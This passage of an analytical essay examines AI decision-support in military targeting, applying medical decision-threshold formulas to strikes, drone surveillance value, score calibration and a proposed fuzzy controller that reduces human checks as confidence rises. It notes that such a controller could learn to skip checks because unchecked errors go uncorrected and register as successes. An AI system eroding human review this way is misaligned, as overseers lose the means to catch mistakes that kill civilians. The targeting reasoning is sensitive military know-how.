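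In an example from an article in The Cove, an officer receives a recommendation with a score of 0.94 from an ally's model. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to help. The officer asks whether the ally's standard or their own applies. According to the article, an Australian commander answers to Australian law, whoever built the software. But the ally may hold the test results, so the commander could be responsible for a judgement without having the information needed to make it well. The article leaves open whether a force should repeat its legal review when the underlying model changes. A new version can have different errors, which is a good reason to repeat the review.

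Britain's policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them. Dorsey notes that the UN talks on such weapons have not covered decision-support systems.

A commander who approves an unlawful strike is directly responsible for that decision. Command responsibility, under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, is a separate rule for superiors who fail to prevent or punish violations by their subordinates. The subordinates here are the officers who use a program, not the program itself. Suppose a general orders them to approve strikes on every building scored above 0.85, then receives test results showing that a third of those buildings are civilian. If the general leaves the order in place and unlawful attacks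 follow, an investigation should examine the general's conduct as well as that of the officers who approved the strikes.

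## Deciding on a recommendation

When the law permits an attack, the commander still has to decide whether the building is likely enough to be a command post. Doctors face a similar question when they decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it makes sense, and their reasoning also applies to a strike.

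### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a building is a command post. Let B be the benefit of a right attack, meaning how much better it is to attack a real command post than to leave it alone. Let H be the harm of a wrong attack, meaning how much worse it is to attack some other building than to leave that alone. Attacking gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it beats doing nothing only if

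pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (H + B)

This is a simpler version of Schmitt and Schauss's formula. If H is nine times B, the threshold is 0.90. If H is 19 times B, the threshold is 0.95, because the benefit of 19 correct attacks then equals the harm of one wrong attack.

If the example building has a 40 per cent chance of being a command post, attacking it would make sense only if the harm of a mistake were less than two-thirds of the benefit of being right (B). If a strike on a real command post would kill families living upstairs, their deaths reduce B. If those deaths outweigh the military gain, B is negative, and the attack is wrong even if the building is certain to be a command post.

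### Limits of the formula

H and B have no common unit, which also makes proportionality hard to calculate, but a commander can still use the formula to work out what an approval implies. Approving an attack at 0.90 implies that a mistake would be at most nine times as bad as a success would be good. A commander who finds that hard to say aloud should not approve the attack.

In medicine, the patient who risks the side effects is also the one who may get better. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a factor for how heavily the patient weighs harm against benefit, and a doctor can ask the patient for it. In targeting, the army gets the benefit while the people in the building bear the harm, and nobody asks them how they weigh the two. An army that chooses its own value for H has a reason to choose a low one. Even in medicine, few clinicians use the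 model, partly because its thresholds can look implausible compared with the ones doctors act on.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. In targeting, this could happen if p were the probability that a building is a "valid target" and staff had already considered the danger to civilians when deciding what counts as valid. The formula would then subtract that danger again. To avoid this, p should be the probability of a factual claim, such as that the building is in use as a command post today.

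The law prohibits some trade-offs that the formula would allow. The formula can therefore provide a reason to refuse a lawful attack, but it cannot justify an unlawful one.

The probability is itself uncertain. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that in classical decision theory a firm estimate of 0.95 and a shaky one count the same if the decision has to be made now. But they add that many people think it wrong to cause harm without concrete evidence, which is why courts keep hearsay from juries. Doubt about a very high score also usually lowers the estimate, since there is little room for it to rise. Suppose staff think that a system's scores of 0.96 are either accurate or right only 80 per cent of the time, and consider the two equally likely. The probability to use is the average, 0.88, which is well below a threshold of 0.95.

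### The value of another look

The choice is rarely only between attacking and leaving a building alone. Suppose a second building is either a command post with no residents or an ordinary home, and the chance of a command post is 0.75. A drone could watch it for an evening. It would detect residents at 90 per cent of homes, but would also report them at 10 per cent of command posts, perhaps because soldiers had hung out washing. Of 1,000 such buildings, the drone would divide them like this:

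| Drone's report | Command posts | Homes | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residents | 675 | 25 | 96% |
| Residents | 75 | 225 | 25% |

With H = 19B, attacking all 1,000 buildings without watching them first would gain 750B and lose 4,750B, so it would be better to attack none. Attacking only the 700 where the drone saw no residents would gain 675B but destroy 25 homes, a loss of 475B. The evening's watch therefore allows a net gain of 200B, or 0.2B for each of the 1,000 buildings, before accounting for the drone and the delay.

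A look is useful only if it could change the decision. According to Pauker and Kassirer, a doctor should order a medical test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. For this drone and H = 19B, the thresholds are about 0.68 and 0.994. Below 0.68, the probability would stay under 0.95 even after a report of no residents, and above 0.994 it would stay over 0.95 even after a report of residents.

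A second look at a target does not always help. If the family living in a building is out at work when the drone passes, a second pass at the same hour the next day will miss them too. A pass at a different hour, or a different kind of source, is more likely to show that people live there.

### When waiting costs more than it yields

Suppose H equals B for the same building, so the threshold is 0.50. Attacking at once would gain 0.50B on average, and looking first would gain 0.65B. Looking first is worth less if the enemy might leave during the wait. Attacking at once is better by this calculation when the chance of losing the target is above about 22 per cent, assuming the drone would see the enemy leave.

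With H = 19B, attacking at once would lose 4B on average. The risk that the target will move therefore does not justify striking now, because if looking first is impossible, leaving the building alone is better than attacking it. If a command post is about to direct an attack, destroying it would save lives, which raises B and lowers the threshold, but this does not make the building more likely to be a command post. The claim that an attack is coming also needs its own evidence.

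Friedman and Zeckhauser compare two presidents' decisions. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they had found no other parts of the programme and told President Bush that their confidence was low. The reactor there was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk, and he did not strike. Analysts were less certain about bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. President Obama asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010, but by the following spring analysts had no feasible ways left to collect it, and each further week raised the risk that the people inside would notice the surveillance or leave. He ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider it decisive that he could no longer expect to learn much more by waiting.

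Disagreement among analysts can make officials want to wait for information that is unlikely to help. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave three hypothetical decisions, including a drone strike, to 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career officers and security officials. The students rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported gathering more information. When they were told that more study was unlikely to change the estimate, average support was 4.31 if the analysts agreed and 5.01 if they disagreed. When they were told that more study could change it, disagreement made almost no difference (5.19 and 5.32). A commander who sees a split panel of agents may react in the same way, so the screen should also show whether anything could settle the dispute in time.

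Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the information to decide, and that decisions made with more than 70 per cent tend to come too late. These percentages are shares of the available information, which nobody can measure, not probabilities of being right. A commander who took the rule as permission to attack the example building with a 40 per cent probability of being right would be confusing the two.

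### What a score or a vote may do

As a working principle, signs of uncertainty can justify stopping an attack, delaying it, or changing its target, timing or weapon, but no score or vote is enough to authorise one. The case for an attack depends on several claims, and a high score usually supports only one of them, while serious doubt about any of them is enough reason to stop.

Wrongly holding back is also easier to correct than wrongly striking, because a commander can often reconsider a decision to wait but cannot undo a strike on a clinic.

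One objection is that a score can make the difference between approval and refusal. If everything else is in order and a calibrated score raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.97, the commander approves because of the score. The principle allows this, because the score is evidence and should count, but it forbids treating the score as sufficient. A commander who would still have approved, at the same score, after learning that a family was asleep inside was relying on the score alone.

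The enemy could also exploit the principle by planting reports of families in its headquarters. A warning only has to prompt a check, and the commander can set it aside if the check contradicts it. When there is no time to check, the false report may protect the headquarters, which is a real drawback of the principle. Missile defence is another exception. A ship may have seconds to react, so its captain may have to let software fire at anything that meets certain conditions. The captain then makes the judgement in advance, which is possible for fast objects in a limited area but not for buildings in a city.

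The US military's response to the Minab strike partly fits the principle. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that finds a playground in a new image of an old naval base can stop a strike. A finding of no mismatch is weaker evidence, and it is useless if the software compared two old images.

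### Four cases

A system gives a 0.95 probability that a warehouse is military, and its scores have proved accurate for warehouses in the same city. One agent objects, citing last week's delivery record, which lists the building as a food-aid depot. The system's past accuracy is not a good reason to dismiss the objection, because it was measured on warehouses in general, and few of them had a document like this. The commander should ask whether the system had the delivery record when it calculated the score. If it did not, and such records turn up six times as often for civilian warehouses as for military ones, the odds that the building is military fall from 19 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1, and the probability falls from 95 to 76 per cent. A call to the aid agency might settle the matter.

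In another district, all five agents identify a farmhouse as a command post, and each cites a dozen records. All 60 records come from one drone that circled the farm for three hours. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor can flood a data stream this way, leading both people and computers to give it too much weight. The agents' agreement shows that they interpreted the drone's video the same way. The commander should ask what another source would show if the farm were only a farm, and have someone look for it. Tractors going out each morning would be evidence against a command post, while a burst of military radio traffic would support the identification.

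A third system has a good test record on open farmland, but the fighting has moved into a city. It marks an apartment block as a command post in all 20 runs. The commander should ask how often the system has been right in cities. If nobody knows, the commander should treat the result as a tip about where to look, and an analyst who has not seen it should judge the image. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set conditions in advance for using a system and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

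Running the software repeatedly doesn't help if it leaves out something that matters. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which programs matched weapons to targets. Not all of their suggestions were workable. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. A program that ignores the weather could make the same suggestion on every run.

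The hardest case is a patrol under mortar fire. Three of five agents on a panel judge that the mortar is in a walled yard nearby, and two disagree. If their errors are correlated as in the earlier calculation, the majority is right about 58 per cent of the time. The danger to the patrol raises B, so the formula might permit a strike even at 58 per cent. But the commander should first ask whether anyone can see, hear or track where the rounds are coming from. A radar track to the yard would raise the probability to 93 per cent if such a track is nine times as likely when the mortar is there as when it is not. Without such evidence, the commander should next consider what would protect the patrol whichever side of the panel is right, such as smoke or a move behind cover. If the commander does fire on the yard, the justification is the radar track and the danger to the patrol. These can justify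 a strike despite the two dissenting agents, and even a unanimous vote would not have been enough without them.

### Letting confidence decide how much to check

Checking every case this carefully takes people and time. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose rationing the checks. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If an analyst had to inspect every detection, most would wait while the targets moved or opened fire.

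Their design has two inputs, the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A controller then chooses how much people must check:

| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Verify the software's output at every step |
| Moderate | Inspect the identification or the risk assessment if either misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | Review the case only at the final approval |

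A person makes the final decision to fire at every level.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories and so avoids sudden jumps at a cut-off. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". One rule applies to each of the four combinations, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each rule sets the level of checking at minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). If two rules set it at moderate, one at minimum and one at maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. The controller selects minimum checks if the average is below 0.25, maximum checks if it is above 0.75, and moderate checks in between.

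Directing scarce attention to where doubt is greatest is sensible, but it works only if the scores are calibrated. Lowrance and colleagues treat the softmax score as the probability that the target is in the image. The experimental Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time while indicating 90 per cent, so a commander with a high tolerance for risk would have thought its output needed only minimum checks. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets can fail on winter images of hidden ones. Neither of their controller's two inputs measures how unfamiliar an image is, but the controller can accept more inputs, and such a measure should be added.

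The dial also combines danger to the commander's own troops and danger to civilians in one setting. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept little risk in a crowded city and more in open country, or when troops are about to be overrun. But if troops are about to be overrun inside a city, the commander cannot express both concerns with one setting.

The officer who gives final approval is meant to catch errors that the skipped checks would have caught. At the minimum level, that officer reviews a target, a weapon choice and a risk estimate that all came from software. Pfaff, one of the three authors, has since cited an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Even if that overstates the effect of complacency, it is a good reason not to rely solely on one officer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

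Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn which checks to skip, with rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. This could go badly wrong because people would not correct mistakes in decisions they hadn't checked. The software would count those decisions as successes and learn to skip more checks.

The design was untested, and experiments were proposed as the next step. In a safer version, low confidence could add checks, but high confidence could never remove the check for civilians. A random sample of high-confidence cases would also go for full checking. If the scores are right 95 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 should contain about five errors. Ten or more would be a sign that the scores are too high.

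### A thousand approvals

Even perfect calibration leaves many errors when the number of attacks is large. If a force approves 1,000 attacks, each with a calibrated probability of 0.95 that the target is correct, about 50 will be on the wrong target. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. At the same probability, 15 to 25 of these would be wrong each day, and about 650 of the campaign's 13,000 targets would be wrong in total.

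These figures are only illustrations. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance, and radars and missile launchers are usually easier to identify than command posts in houses. A threshold of 0.95 is also a minimum, so if the approved cases average 0.98, a thousand approvals would produce about 20 errors.

If errors occur independently, 1,000 approvals at 0.95 will usually include between about 36 and 64 errors. A shared cause, such as an old database, could instead produce a long run without errors and then hundreds at once. Someone therefore has to watch the total. An officer who approves 20 cases a day at 0.95 will approve an average of one wrong target a day, even though each approval looked reasonable.

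### The cost of caution

Delay and refusal also lead to deaths. Suppose 100 buildings each have a 90 per cent chance of being a command post and are otherwise homes, and the threshold for attack is 95 per cent. Refusing to attack would spare about 10 homes but leave about 90 command posts free to direct attacks. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that some scholars think professional cultures that discourage risk-taking make security officials underconfident, which can also lead to bad decisions.

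The threshold already accounts for these lives, because the benefit of destroying a headquarters includes saving the people it would otherwise kill. If that makes H only five times B, the threshold falls to 0.83 and the attacks pass. Commanders should argue about B openly and not add a margin of caution afterwards.

A cautious force could also gather more information instead of refusing to attack. If the drone from the earlier example watched all 100 buildings, it would report no residents at 81 of the 90 command posts and at one of the 10 homes. The force could then attack those 82 buildings, each with a probability of nearly 99 per cent of being a command post. It would miss nine command posts, compared with all 90 if it refused every attack.

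Software can free up some of the time needed for such checks. In the Air Force experiment, programs took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The force chooses whether to use all of the saved time for more strikes or keep some of it for checks.

People also make mistakes without AI, as the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey and the crew of the Vincennes did. A well-tested system may be more accurate than a tired analyst, and if it is, refusing to use it could kill more civilians. This supports using AI as evidence, with the same checks that a human recommendation would get, but it does not show that a score can replace those checks.

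Total errors can also rise as accuracy improves, if the number of strikes grows enough. CSIS describes the first day's strikes on Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If AI halved an error rate of 10 per cent while strikes rose from 100 to 1,000, strikes on wrong targets would rise from 10 to 50 and strikes on right targets from 90 to 950. Whether that is an improvement depends on H and B, and on whether the extra strikes were worth making.

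The objection is strongest when delay is deadly and no further evidence is available, as might be true for the patrol. It is much weaker for a building that a drone can watch tonight.

### Tonight's decision on the example building

Nothing in the report suggests that an attack directed from the example building is imminent, so the commander should decline the strike for now and order the drone watch, which would either raise the probability from 40 per cent to 70 or lower it to 20.

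At a threshold of 95 per cent, neither result would justify an attack. If the drone footage shows no military visitors, the staff can take the building off the target list and ask whether the vehicles outside belong to a headquarters somewhere else. If it shows visitors, more nights of watching would help. Visitors on three nights would raise the probability to about 97 per cent if each night were independent evidence. The nights may not be independent, though, because the same innocent visitor could come every evening.

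Even 97 per cent certainty that the building is a headquarters would not remove the risk to the families. The drone operators should also look for children, lights upstairs and people who stay until morning, and staff should ask the informant how many families moved in and when. If officers come to the house at night and leave before dawn, the commander may be able to strike their vehicle on an empty road instead. If the officers never leave and the families stay, the commander has to judge, without help from the 0.87 on the screen, whether destroying this headquarters is worth those people's lives.
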